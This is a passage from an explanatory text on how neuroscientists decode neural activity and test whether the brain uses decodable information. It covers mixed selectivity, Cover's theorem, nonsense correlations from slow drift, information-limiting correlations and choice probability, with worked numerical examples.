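The likely reason is that neurons preferring the same viewpoint tend to be close together, while neurons preferring the same identity are more scattered. Averaging within a voxel therefore preserves viewpoint preferences but tends to cancel opposite identity preferences. A downstream neuron could still distinguish one face from another if it received input only from neurons that prefer one of them.

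*Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* (2015) reports that identity can be decoded from fMRI of a human face region, in an experiment that compared two people's faces. The failure in monkeys therefore does not apply to all fMRI studies of faces. Kravitz, Peng and Baker could decode the spatial layout of scenes from the parahippocampal place area, but not what kind of scenes they were. De-Wit and colleagues point out the difficulty of interpreting this null result. The area may represent only layout, or a few scattered neurons may distinguish the kinds of scene without detectably changing the voxels' signals.

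### Patterns that differ when people make mistakes

Researchers can look for a link to behaviour by comparing trials that people answer correctly with trials they get wrong. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher did this in the shape experiment described earlier, where only the lateral occipital patterns differed between correct and incorrect trials. They suggested that the brain reads out some patterns during a task, while others are epiphenomenal, meaning they don't affect performance.

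The result shows that equally decodable patterns can relate differently to behaviour, which decoding accuracy alone would not reveal. But it does not show that the brain ignored early visual cortex, because most visual signals reach the lateral occipital cortex through the early areas. If those areas respond normally on every trial and mistakes arise later, their patterns will be equally informative on correct and incorrect trials even though the task depends on those areas. The neurons there may be essential even if the coarse pattern that fMRI detects plays no causal role.

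The lateral occipital result has alternative explanations too. People who briefly stop paying attention may make more mistakes and have weaker patterns even in areas that play no part in the decision. The decision may also change the pattern, since later areas send signals back to visual cortex. fMRI cannot easily separate these possibilities because the blood response lasts several seconds and combines activity from before and after the decision.

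### Distance from the decoder's boundary

A decoder's boundary can also be used to predict how quickly people respond. For a linear decoder with weights w and cut-off c, the distance of an activity pattern r from the boundary is

d = |w·r − c| / ‖w‖

Suppose the weights for two voxels are 3 and 4, so ‖w‖ is 5, and the cut-off is 10. A picture of a dog that produces responses of 2 and 3 lies at a distance of (6 + 12 − 10)/5 = 1.6 from the boundary. A picture of a snail that produces responses of 2 and 1.5 lies at (6 + 6 − 10)/5 = 0.4. The decoder classifies both as animals, but the snail is closer to the boundary. If the brain decides in a similar way, people should take longer to say the snail is an animal.

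Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015) tested this idea with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures from outside the head the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. MEG locates activity less precisely than fMRI but tracks it millisecond by millisecond. They found that distance from the boundary correlated with reaction time during the period when category was most decodable, and suggested that the brain begins to read out category information when it is most available. J. Brendan Ritchie later led the argument against the decoder's dictum, in which he and his co-authors recommend connecting decoders to behaviour in ways like this.

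A correlation with reaction time is more informative than accuracy because the researchers train the decoder on categories, not on reaction times. The decoder could easily have separated animals from objects without predicting which animals people find difficult to categorize. The timing of the brain pattern is also informative, since a pattern that appeared only after people had responded could not have guided their answers.

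But the same correlation can arise in an area that the brain does not use for the task. Suppose the clarity of the pictures, k, varies with a variance of 1. In some area, the distance from the boundary is k plus noise, and reaction time, in suitable units, is −k plus independent noise, where each noise term has a variance of 1. Distance and reaction time then have a covariance of −1 and a variance of 2 each, so their correlation is −1/2. Silencing the area would still leave reaction times unchanged, because clarity affects them by another route.

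Researchers can reduce this problem by showing the same picture repeatedly and testing whether people respond faster on trials when the pattern is further from the boundary. That removes differences between pictures, but fluctuations in attention can still affect both the pattern and the response time, and the area may hold a copy of a signal that another area uses. Studies of choice probability in single neurons face the same difficulties, although they record signals that a downstream neuron could receive.

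## Why almost any variable can be decoded from a large population

Animals often have to respond to a combination of two things rather than to either one alone. Suppose a monkey sees two pictures in turn, each of a cat or a dog, and has to release a lever if they differ. The correct answer is the exclusive-or of the two pictures: release for cat then dog or dog then cat, and hold for the two matching pairs. Let a be 1 if the first picture shows a dog and 0 if it shows a cat, and define b in the same way for the second picture. If neuron 1 has response a and neuron 2 has response b, a linear decoder with cut-off c gives the right answers only if

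w₁ > c, w₂ > c, 0 < c and w₁ + w₂ < c

The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2c, which is greater than c because c is positive, so the last condition cannot hold. No choice of weights works, even without noise. Adding a neuron that responds to a + b doesn't help, because the decoder could already compute a + b from the first two neurons. The decoder can succeed if we instead add a neuron that fires only when both pictures show dogs. Its response is r₃ = ab, and r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ equals 0 for matching pictures and 1 for different ones.

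A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several variables. The selectivity is linear if the variables' effects add, as in a + b, and nonlinear if they don't, as in ab. With enough neurons that have varied nonlinear mixed selectivity, a linear decoder can recover almost any grouping of an experiment's conditions, including groupings that are useless to the animal.

### Counting the groupings

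The average activity in each condition is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. With eight conditions, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the points to the two sides of a decoder's boundary. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover published a theorem that gives the number of these groupings a linear decoder can achieve. For P points in N dimensions, and a decoder with a cut-off, the number is

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N)]

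where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The points must be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to the number of dimensions. Eight points in two dimensions allow 2 × (1 + 7 + 21) = 58 groupings. Three dimensions allow 128, and seven allow all 256. Seven are enough because the decoder then has eight adjustable numbers, seven weights and a cut-off, with which to produce eight required outputs.

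Now suppose the eight conditions come from three yes-or-no variables, and each of three neurons follows one variable. The points are the corners of a cube. They are not in general position, because the four corners of each face lie on one plane, and a linear decoder can achieve only 104 groupings. The decoder can make only seven of the 35 possible splits of the corners into two groups of four. Three of these seven are the variables themselves, and each of the other four separates a corner and its three neighbours from the rest.

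A recording of hundreds of neurons has one axis per neuron, and so far more axes than most experiments have conditions. Unless the neurons' tuning is as orderly as the cube's, some boundary will separate the conditions for every possible grouping. Even with only 100 neurons, a boundary exists for half of all possible groupings of 202 conditions, provided the responses are in general position.

But the theorem does not account for noise. If neuron 3 in the first example responded a tenth as strongly to two dogs, the decoder would need a weight of −20 instead of −2, and ten times as much of that neuron's noise would enter the sum. Noise is probably why Hung and colleagues' decoder did worse on arbitrary groups of pictures than on natural ones, although it had far more recording sites than pictures. Comparing a variable with arbitrary groupings is a useful control because it shows whether the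 population's responses make that variable especially easy to decode.

### Dimensionality in prefrontal cortex

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) measured how many groupings can be decoded from real neurons. They analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys had to recognise a matching sequence. In others, they had to recall the original by looking at the two objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions. Many neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. For example, one responded mainly to two of the objects when they appeared second, but only in the recall task and only after one particular first object.

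The researchers first tested whether they could decode which of two tasks a monkey was doing when no single neuron's responses seemed to depend on the task. They added noise to each neuron's responses so that its average was the same in both tasks. Early in the trial, a decoder could no longer identify the task. Later, when the monkey had more objects to remember, the decoder's accuracy rose well above chance, because the neurons still responded differently to particular combinations of task and objects.

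They then trained linear decoders on many arbitrary groupings of the conditions and estimated how many such groupings could be decoded. They took the base-2 logarithm of this number as the dimensionality, so the maximum for 24 conditions was 24. The dimensionality of the prefrontal responses reached this maximum while the monkeys were remembering both objects, whereas that of simulated neurons that each responded to one variable stayed below 8. To estimate the dimensionality of larger populations, Rigotti and colleagues created artificial neurons by swapping the object labels in the recorded responses. The results for larger populations therefore depend on the assumption that unrecorded neurons have similar selectivity for other objects.

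On error trials in the recall task, dimensionality fell well below its maximum of 12, but a decoder could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the neurons' mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues ruled out explanations based on differences in the number of trials, average firing rate and variability of single neurons. They hypothesize that downstream neurons need the nonlinear component to produce the correct response.

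Mice show a similar pattern in a task that requires an exclusive-or. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023), the correct turn depended on the combination of an earlier and a later cue. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, had 86 per cent less information about this combination on error trials than on correct ones, a larger drop than in V1.

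Both results link behaviour to the combinations of variables more closely than decoding alone could. But a lapse of attention could explain both the loss and the errors, just as it could explain why fMRI patterns differed on error trials. Rigotti and colleagues point out that signals unrelated to the task disturb nonlinear mixed selectivity more easily than other kinds of selectivity.

### Flexibility and the cost to inference

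Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that neurons mix variables because this makes information accessible to simple readouts. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell could take part in only one task, two or three tasks would occupy the whole area, so cells probably take part in several. High dimensionality also makes new tasks easier to learn, because a downstream neuron can learn a new grouping by changing the strengths of its own synapses, without any change in the population that supplies its input.

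This is a good explanation of why the brain might want such a population, but it also makes decoding weaker evidence of use. Rigotti and colleagues' 24 conditions can be assigned to two classes in 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) ways, and the monkeys' task required very few of them. If a decoder would succeed on almost any of these groupings, its success on the one the experimenter chose to test hardly changes the probability that the brain uses it.

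Restricting the decoder to weighted sums does little here to limit which variables can be decoded. It excludes some variables when there are many conditions and the population has few dimensions. With 24 conditions and 24 dimensions by Rigotti and colleagues' measure, it excludes none. So the argument for flexible readout supports the claim that a later stage *could* read the variable, but not that it *does*.

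The problem extends beyond prefrontal cortex. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani and colleagues compared cortical regions and found that neurons fell into distinct groups with similar responses in only a few regions, all primary sensory areas. The dimensionality of the task variables was higher in cognitive regions, but the number of groupings of task conditions that a linear decoder could separate was close to its maximum in every region. Decoding a task variable from one of these regions therefore reveals little about where the brain uses it.

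### Testing on conditions the decoder has not seen

Testing a decoder on conditions that were absent from its training is stricter than ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test trials come from the same conditions. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used this stricter test in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, training the decoder on some conditions and testing it on the rest. They call its accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance, and say that a variable has an abstract format if this accuracy is significantly higher than it would be if the points representing the conditions were at random locations.

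Suppose there are two contexts, each with a rewarded and an unrewarded condition, and a linear decoder learns to tell the contexts apart using only the rewarded conditions. If the population's responses to the four conditions are random points in a space with many dimensions, the decoder will probably be at chance on the unrewarded conditions. If the responses form a square, with context along one side and reward along the other, it will succeed, because the difference between contexts is the same with or without reward. However, a linear decoder cannot read out the exclusive-or of context and reward from a square, because that would require separating one pair of diagonally opposite corners from the other.

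When the responses form a slightly distorted square, a context decoder can generalize from rewarded to unrewarded conditions, and the exclusive-or of context and reward can still be decoded. Let neuron 1 respond to context, a, neuron 2 to reward, b, and neuron 3 weakly to their combination, with r₃ = ½ab. In the rewarded conditions, the responses are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, ½). A decoder that uses their difference, (1, 0, ½), as its weights gets sums of 0 and 1.25, with a cut-off halfway between them at 0.625. In the unrewarded conditions, the responses are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the same decoder classifies both correctly, with sums of 0 and 1. The exclusive-or equals r₁ + r₂ − 4r₃.

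Bernardi and colleagues looked for this arrangement in monkeys that saw one of four images on each trial and had to hold or release a button. The correct action and the reward for each image depended on the context, which switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. After a switch, the monkeys made mistakes on the first image. They then performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they had inferred that the other rules had changed too.

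Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, reward and action. Neurons in the monkeys' hippocampus and two prefrontal areas represented several variables in an abstract format, including context, which could not be identified from any image. A linear decoder could also separate the two groups in many of the other splits. The arrangement of the activity patterns changed with events in the task and with the monkeys' performance.

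Decoding that generalises across conditions is better evidence of a usable format than ordinary decoding, because a downstream neuron that learned the context in some conditions could respond correctly in others without further learning. The monkeys' inferences show a similar kind of generalisation. But the test uses the experimenter's decoder, and a signal unrelated to the decision can pass it. If a monkey fidgets more in one context, and this raises the same neurons' firing in every condition, a decoder will generalise by detecting the fidgeting.

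Courellis and colleagues (2024) found an abstract format in people by recording single neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of neurosurgical patients during a reasoning task. The format appeared in the hippocampus, and only after patients had learned to make the inferences. It was similar whether they learned from verbal instructions or by trial and error. In *The shape of our thoughts*, members of the team suggest that the hippocampus plays an important role in acquiring and using abstract knowledge quickly. The timing supports this view, though the hippocampus could also be reflecting an inference made elsewhere. Courellis's dissertation (2025) links neurons to behaviour more directly, showing that the state of context neurons in the medial frontal cortex just after an instruction predicted how much switching tasks would impair a patient's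 performance.

Other recordings show generalisation alongside mixed selectivity. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys decided whether two numbers were the same or different, which has the structure of an exclusive-or. Their prefrontal activity first represented the numbers in detail and then the decision, in a form that carried over to new pairs of numbers. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from people chasing prey in a computer game. Hippocampal neurons responded to combinations of the player's gaze direction and the positions of the player, prey and predator. Recordings cannot establish that this geometry enables generalisation, as the title states, because an arrangement may permit generalisation without the person relying on it.

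### Slow drift and the price of Bitcoin

All of these decoders detect a real relationship between activity and the conditions, but decoding can also succeed when there is none. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared the firing of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice with the price of Bitcoin at the time of each recording. The correlation was statistically significant for 70.5 per cent of the neurons, but for only 4.9 per cent when he replaced the price with random numbers. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 34.7 per cent of the neurons still correlated significantly with the Bitcoin price.

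Firing rates in mice can correlate with market prices that have no effect on the mice, because both change slowly and two slow trends often rise or fall together by chance. A standard test treats each minute as a separate observation, but each minute is very similar to the one before, so the recording contains far fewer independent observations than the test assumes.

Some of the drift is technical. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the example of a neuron that an electrode loses after the first 100 trials. If those trials form one block of the task, the neuron will seem to signal the block. Drift can also come from the brain. *EEG Signals Index a Global Signature of Arousal* (2022) describes slow changes across whole populations of neurons, with an average timescale of about 32 minutes.

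This error is especially likely with internal variables that change slowly. One example is an action value, the reward an animal expects from an action, which changes gradually as the animal learns. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018) shows that a standard analysis can classify neurons as coding action values even when their activity is a random walk, in which each trial's firing rate differs from the last by a random step.

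Cross-validation often fails to catch the error. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons and an unrelated block variable over 200 trials. When he chose the test trials at random, the neurons appeared to help predict the block in every simulation, because each test trial had neighbours in the training set with almost the same activity and usually the same block. Testing on continuous stretches of trials reduced the rate of false successes to 54 per cent. Training only on earlier trials reduced it to 1 per cent, but the rate was still 61 per cent for a variable that drifted like the neurons.

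The most reliable control requires a variable that the experimenter generates at random. In Harris's pseudosession method, a computer generates many artificial block sequences using the same random rule as the experiment. The experimenter trains a decoder on each artificial sequence with the original neural activity, then checks whether the real sequence is easier to decode than nearly all of them. Drift makes the artificial sequences as easy to decode as it makes the real one, so it no longer produces a false positive. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) uses pseudosessions for the side on which a stimulus appeared, but different controls for variables that depend on the animal, such as its choices.

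For such variables, Harris recommends a control that pairs each session's neural activity with behaviour from other sessions. Decoding should work better when the two come from the same session. He asks for at least five sessions and warns that the control can fail if, for instance, recording quality and the animal's performance both decline across sessions.

With a single session, the experimenter can shift one record in time relative to the other and test whether the true alignment predicts best. This linear shift method is valid if at least one record is stationary, meaning its statistical properties do not depend on the time since the session began. A variable that consistently rises as animals tire is not stationary. When Meijer compared neurons with prices from other dates, 5.6 per cent were significant, and the linear shift method gave 4.2 per cent, both close to the 5 per cent expected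 by chance. Shuffling the prices left 41.5 per cent significant, because shuffling destroys the slow trend that causes the false positives.

Movement requires a further control because it does affect neurons. *Response outcome gates the effect of spontaneous cortical state fluctuations* (2023) reports that cortical firing rates varied with movement and pupil size. If an animal runs more in one block than another, a pseudosession test can correctly show that the block affects the neurons, but the decoder may be detecting the running.

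The experimenter therefore has to test whether the neurons follow the block after accounting for the running. Pseudosessions cannot answer this, because nobody knows exactly how the animal would have run under a different sequence of blocks. Harris proposes an approximate test across several sessions. For each pair of sessions, the experimenter removes from one session's neural activity everything that a weighted sum of either session's running record can explain. If the neurons follow the block, what is left should match that session's own blocks better than the other's. This removes only the linear effects of measured movements, so an unnoticed twitch could still explain the match. To test whether neurons respond to running itself, Harris recommends making the animal run at random times.

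## When a decoder performs better than the animal

Researchers can compare an animal's discrimination threshold with that of a decoder applied to the activity of the animal's neurons. If the decoder does worse, the animal must be using something the decoder left out, such as other neurons or the timing of spikes. If the decoder does better, the activity contains more information than the animal's choices reflect, and we can't assume that the animal uses whatever the decoder used. Latham and Pouget expect the information in the early stages of an efficient brain to match behaviour, because such a brain would lose little information between early and later stages.

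### Ruling out a code

A decoder's failure rules out a code only if the decoder had every relevant neuron, as much time as the animal had, and the best possible way of reading that code. Jacobs and colleagues (2009) tried to meet these conditions in the retina, which all visual information must pass through to reach the brain. They recorded from the output cells that an animal would use for a visual task and applied an optimal decoder to the spikes over the same period that the animal had. A decoder that only counted spikes did worse than the animal. The brain must therefore use some finer feature of the spike trains, although this result alone does not identify which one.

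In a study by Luna and colleagues (2005), monkeys felt two vibrations, one after the other, and reported which had the higher frequency. The researchers tested five possible codes in single neurons of the primary somatosensory cortex, and all five carried information about frequency. A decoder that used the intervals between spikes did better than the monkeys, while one that counted spikes, mostly from the first 250 milliseconds of each vibration, did about as well as the monkeys. The monkeys also tended to judge longer vibrations as faster, as they would if they relied on a spike count, because longer vibrations produce more spikes.

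The effect of duration is better evidence that the monkey uses a spike count than the matching thresholds are. The thresholds matched for single neurons, but the monkey can combine many neurons, and a count across all of them might have been far more precise than the monkey's judgments.

### Single neurons that rival a monkey

Britten and colleagues (1992) found a similar match in vision. Monkeys watched a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported the direction of motion. The researchers adjusted the size, speed and direction of the pattern to suit the MT neuron they were recording. On the same trials, most of these neurons were about as sensitive as the monkey.

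If 100 such neurons had independent noise, together they would have 100 times the information of one neuron and a tenth of its threshold. Britten and colleagues suggested that the monkeys did no better because they relied either on a few independent neurons or on a much larger group with correlated noise.

The comparison between decoder and animal depends on how long the decoder counts spikes. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, note that a readout can gain precision by adding neurons or by counting for longer, so sensitivity alone is not enough to infer how many neurons an animal uses. Britten and colleagues showed the dots for two seconds. If a monkey decided after half a second, a decoder restricted to that time would have roughly a quarter of the information and twice the threshold, and the typical neuron would be less sensitive than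 the monkey.

Correlated noise can prevent a large group from being much better than one neuron. Suppose N neurons have the same slope and variance, each has information J₁, and every pair has a noise correlation of ρ. Then

J = N J₁ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which approaches J₁/ρ as N grows. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million neurons have no more than ten times the information of one, and their threshold is about a third of its threshold.

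This limit depends on the neurons having the same slope. If their slopes differ, a decoder can use some neurons to measure the shared noise and subtract it, as with the two neurons in the opening example. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, note that real tuning curves vary more than early theories assumed. Information might then grow without bound even if neurons with similar tuning share more noise, as experimenters usually find.

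### Noise that looks like a change of stimulus

*Information-limiting correlations* (Moreno-Bote et al., 2014) shows that the correlations that do limit information are those that move the population's activity along f′, as a real change of stimulus would. For instance, on one trial the neurons may respond to a grating at 45° as they normally respond to one at 45.5°. A decoder cannot correct this error, because the activity is the same as if the grating had been at 45.5°.

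Let Σ₀ be the covariance of all the other noise, and let J₀ be the information the population would have if that were the only noise. The full covariance is

Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

where ε is the variance of the apparent change in the stimulus. A linear estimate is unbiased if its weights satisfy w·f′ = 1, so its variance is

wᵀΣw = wᵀΣ₀w + ε(w·f′)² = wᵀΣ₀w + ε

Better weights can reduce wᵀΣ₀w, but they have no effect on ε. The smallest possible value of wᵀΣ₀w is 1/J₀, so the best estimate has a variance of 1/J₀ + ε. Since J is the inverse of this variance,

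J = J₀ / (1 + εJ₀)

However many neurons the decoder has, J cannot exceed 1/ε.

Suppose each neuron adds 0.01 to J₀, in units of 1/deg², and ε is 0.25 deg². The thresholds are then:

| Neurons | Threshold without the limiting noise | Threshold with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00° | 1.12° |
| 1,000 | 0.32° | 0.59° |
| 100,000 | 0.03° | 0.50° |

The threshold can never fall below 0.5°, but an experimenter with 100 neurons would struggle to tell 1.12° from 1.00°, and might conclude that the threshold would keep falling as she recorded more neurons.

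Measuring the noise correlations directly would not help her much. If the rest of the noise is independent, the limiting noise in this example gives two neurons with equal slopes a correlation of about 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. The standard error of a correlation is roughly one over the square root of the number of trials, so she would need 160,000 trials to make the error for one pair as small as the correlation. Moreno-Bote and his colleagues expected these correlations to be hidden by larger ones that do not reduce information, but found that fairly simple decoders could detect their effect on information.

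*Information-limiting correlations* claimed that only correlated noise along f′ can limit information, but its proof covered only some covariance matrices. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, extended the proof, showing that the noise must include a component along f′ if information rises towards a limit as an experimenter samples more neurons from a fixed population.

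### Signs of saturation in hundreds of neurons

Decodable information must have some limit, because the retina supplies only a finite amount of information about the stimulus. Researchers disagree about whether an area such as V1 has enough neurons to reach that limit, and about whether the limit is near the animal's threshold.

Rumyantsev and colleagues (2020) recorded from mouse V1 with a microscope that scanned 16 laser beams at once. They reported that correlated noise limited the information in groups of 800 to 1,300 neurons. The largest pattern of noise was perpendicular to the visual signal, so it did not limit the information. The patterns that did were about a tenth as large, and the limit they set was consistent with how well mice see.

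Bartolo and colleagues (2020) recorded more than 500 neurons at once in monkey prefrontal cortex and decoded the direction of eye movements. The average noise correlation was only about 0.001, but information grew much more slowly than the number of neurons. When they removed noise correlations by shuffling the trials separately for each neuron, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

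Kafashan and colleagues got the same pattern from 273 to 386 neurons at a time in V1, in mice watching faint drifting gratings. They fitted the equation for limited information, with J₀ = cN, where c is the average contribution of each neuron. It can be written as

1/J = 1/(cN) + ε

so a plot of 1/J against 1/N should be a straight line that meets the vertical axis at ε. The points lay very close to a line, and the intercept was above zero in every session. They extrapolated that tens of thousands of neurons hold 95 per cent of the information about the direction of drift. Mouse V1 has somewhere between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons, so it would have more than enough. The estimated limit was also compatible with the thresholds of mice in earlier behavioural experiments, which ranged from 6.6° to about 40°, though those experiments used different stimuli.

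### Far better than the mouse

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice. Their decoder's threshold for orientation was 0.35° in V1 and 0.37° in higher visual areas. It could tell 45° from 46° on 95 per cent of test trials, whereas mice in another laboratory's experiment needed a difference of 29°. The type of stimulus and the animals' arousal did not explain the gap. Stringer and colleagues concluded that downstream decoders, rather than noise in sensory cortex, limit a mouse's performance.

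Marius Pachitariu, one of the paper's authors, suspects that the other studies found a limit because they recorded fewer neurons. In Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, he says that more neurons and more stimuli let researchers measure finer differences. Kafashan and colleagues suggest instead that information saturated slowly in the very large recordings because the microscope scanned each neuron about 3 times a second, compared with 30 in their own experiment. Slower scanning adds recording noise, which lowers c, so it takes more neurons to approach the same limit.

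The scanning rate could explain why the decoder's precision did not level off sooner in larger recordings, but it cannot explain a threshold as low as 0.35°. Recording noise makes a decoder less precise, so a better microscope should have given an even lower threshold.

The stimuli probably account for some of the difference. Kafashan and colleagues used gratings at 10 per cent contrast and compared directions 45° apart. When they raised the contrast to 25 per cent, information in the recorded neurons increased in most comparisons, and the estimated limit usually rose too. A limit measured with faint gratings therefore does not apply to clearer ones. Their estimate of the limit was also lower when the two directions were further apart, as they expected for a linear decoder. In the most precise recordings, the gratings were all within 4° of each other, between 43° and 47°.

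### Can a curve reveal a limit?

Some of the apparent saturation may come from the analysis. Suppose information grows without limit as J = √N in some unit, where N is the number of neurons. An experimenter measures J = 10 with 100 neurons and J = 20 with 400. If the experimenter plots 1/J against 1/N, a straight line through the two points meets the vertical axis at 1/30, which implies a limit of 30. But with 10,000 neurons, the true value of J would be 100.

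At 200 neurons, this line is wrong by only about 6 per cent. The points in Kafashan and colleagues' data lay closer to a line than that, so a pure square-root law probably does not describe them. But information could follow the line for a few hundred neurons and then continue to rise. Kafashan and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, and say that only a recording of the whole population could rule it out. Moosavi and colleagues point out more generally that a good fit to the equation for limited information cannot establish a limit, because J₀ need not grow in proportion to N.

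Their own method looks at how the noise is arranged. They divide it into perpendicular directions, where λᵢ is the variance along direction i and θᵢ is the angle between that direction and f′. Linear Fisher information is then a sum over directions:

J = |f′|² Σᵢ cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

As the experimenter adds neurons, the signal |f′|² grows in proportion to their number, N. A direction whose noise grows equally fast contributes a fixed amount of information. But suppose 90 per cent of the signal lies along such a direction and 10 per cent along directions whose noise stays constant. The 10 per cent contributes more and more information as N grows, so the total has no limit. Information is limited only if the share of the signal in the quieter directions shrinks quickly enough as the population grows.

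Moosavi and colleagues applied this to five mice from the very large recordings, each with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons. The signal partly overlapped with the largest noise, which made the neurons redundant, but enough of it lay in less noisy directions for information to keep growing as neurons were added. In one mouse, they estimated that J grows roughly as N to the power 0.52. Ten times as many neurons would therefore reduce the threshold by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 if their noise were independent.

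This analysis also raises doubts about the saturation that Rumyantsev and colleagues reported. They had reduced their recordings to fewer dimensions before estimating information. When Moosavi and colleagues applied that method to simulated neurons with unlimited information, it wrongly showed saturation. This concern is plausible because, in Kafashan and colleagues' data, the dimensions that contained 90 per cent of the noise variance held only 59 per cent of the information.

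However, the claim of unlimited growth is an extrapolation too. It depends on patterns estimated mainly from groups of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons continuing in much larger populations, and it cannot be literally true because the retina is finite. The threshold of 0.35° is more secure because it comes from recorded neurons. Even if information levels off in populations just larger than those recorded, the decoder was still far more precise than the mice.

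### Why an animal might do worse than its neurons

A decoder may outperform the animal simply because it had more time. Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, found that mice judging orientation reached their best performance in under a tenth of a second. The gratings in the very large recordings stayed on for three quarters of a second. If information accumulated steadily, a decoder that used all of that time would have 7.5 times as much information as one that stopped after a tenth of a second, and its threshold would be 2.7 times lower. This advantage is substantial but far too small to explain a hundredfold gap. Experimenters can remove the advantage by decoding only the period the animal uses, as Jacobs and colleagues did.

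Poor motivation could also explain the gap, particularly because the recorded mice were watching passively and the behavioural thresholds came from other animals. In a two-choice task, an animal that guesses on a fifth of trials gets at most 90 per cent right, however easy the stimuli are. Experimenters can therefore use mistakes on very easy trials to help estimate how often it guesses. A larger reward may improve its performance without changing how well the experimenter can decode the stimulus.

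Noise may also enter after the sensory area. Wohrer and Machens include such noise in their model, in which the animal's squared threshold is the variance of the readout plus the variance of the later noise. If the readout had a threshold of 0.35° and the mouse had a threshold of 29°, later noise would have to make up more than 99.9 per cent of the total variance. It seems unlikely that a brain would measure orientation so precisely and then add that much noise.

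A suboptimal readout can make an animal perform much worse than a decoder, even if the brain adds no noise later. The two neurons in the opening example gave a threshold of 0.6° with the best weights. A downstream neuron that added their responses would have a threshold of 1.9°, because it would add the shared noise instead of subtracting it. An experimenter might attribute the extra trial-to-trial variation in its estimates to noise later in the brain, although all of it came from the two recorded neurons.

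Beck and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not noisy, just wrong* that this sort of error is common. Most tasks that matter to an animal require calculations too complicated for the brain to do exactly, so it approximates. An approximation makes different errors on different trials because its inputs differ, and these errors look like noise. Beck and colleagues expect this suboptimal inference to cause most of the variability of behaviour in complex tasks.

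A poor readout matters less when the information is already limited. With 100,000 neurons in the table's example, suppose the brain chose weights that made wᵀΣ₀w ten times larger than it needed to be. Without the limiting noise, the threshold would rise from 0.03° to 0.10°. With it, the threshold would rise only from 0.50° to 0.51°. If an area's information saturates near the animal's threshold, poorly chosen weights would barely raise that threshold. *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?* (Pitkow, 2015) proposes that single neurons predict choices surprisingly well because the brain either reads limited information almost optimally or ignores the neurons' correlations when reading them.

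An experimenter can show an animal exactly the same film of moving dots twice to tell a poor readout from random noise that arises after the sensory neurons. A fixed readout that weights the dots badly will tend to cause the same mistake both times, while random noise will not, though variability in the sensory neurons blurs the difference. Training may also help. If practice lowers the animal's threshold but not the decoder's, the brain has probably learned to use information that was already there. But the animal might just have become more attentive, so the experimenter also has to check whether it improved on easy trials.

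Stringer and colleagues compared neural activity with behaviour in mice performing a discrimination task. Variability in V1 did not explain the variability in the animals' choices, and activity related to behaviour arose across a network of areas outside the sensory cortex. This suggests that the mice's errors arose after V1, but it does not show whether the cause was noise, a poor readout or something like motivation. The researchers suggest that the precise information in V1 may still be useful to a mouse as a first step in some other computation that laboratory tasks do not test.

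Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to compare the animal directly with the whole population, because this requires recording nearly all the relevant neurons over enough trials to measure their joint information. Their test, described earlier, relates neurons to the animal's choices and needs no such recording. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues infer the size of the limiting noise from behavioural thresholds after part of the brain has stopped working, instead of measuring the noise directly. They assume in their calculation that this noise is what limits the animal, so the result cannot be evidence against a surplus of decodable information.

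A decoder could match the animal's performance exactly even if the brain were inefficient. If an earlier area makes a poor approximation, the information it discards never reaches the recorded neurons, so neither the decoder nor the animal can use it. Kafashan and colleagues suspect that such approximations, rather than noise in the eye, are the main reason information saturates in V1.

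## Inferring readout from the covariation of neurons and choices

An animal's threshold can match a decoder's even if the animal's brain never uses the recorded neurons, because both thresholds are averages over many trials. Comparing a neuron's responses with the animal's answers on single trials is a more direct test. The neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and so does the animal's answer when the stimulus is difficult to judge. If the brain uses the neuron to make the judgement, some of the neuron's random variation should affect the answers.

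### Choice probability in MT

Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, looked for this relationship in 299 MT neurons from four monkeys, using the moving-dot task described earlier. On each trial, the dots moved in the neuron's preferred direction or the opposite one, and after two seconds the monkey reported the direction with an eye movement. When few or none of the dots moved together, the monkeys gave different answers to the same stimulus on different trials, so the researchers could sort each neuron's spike counts by answer.

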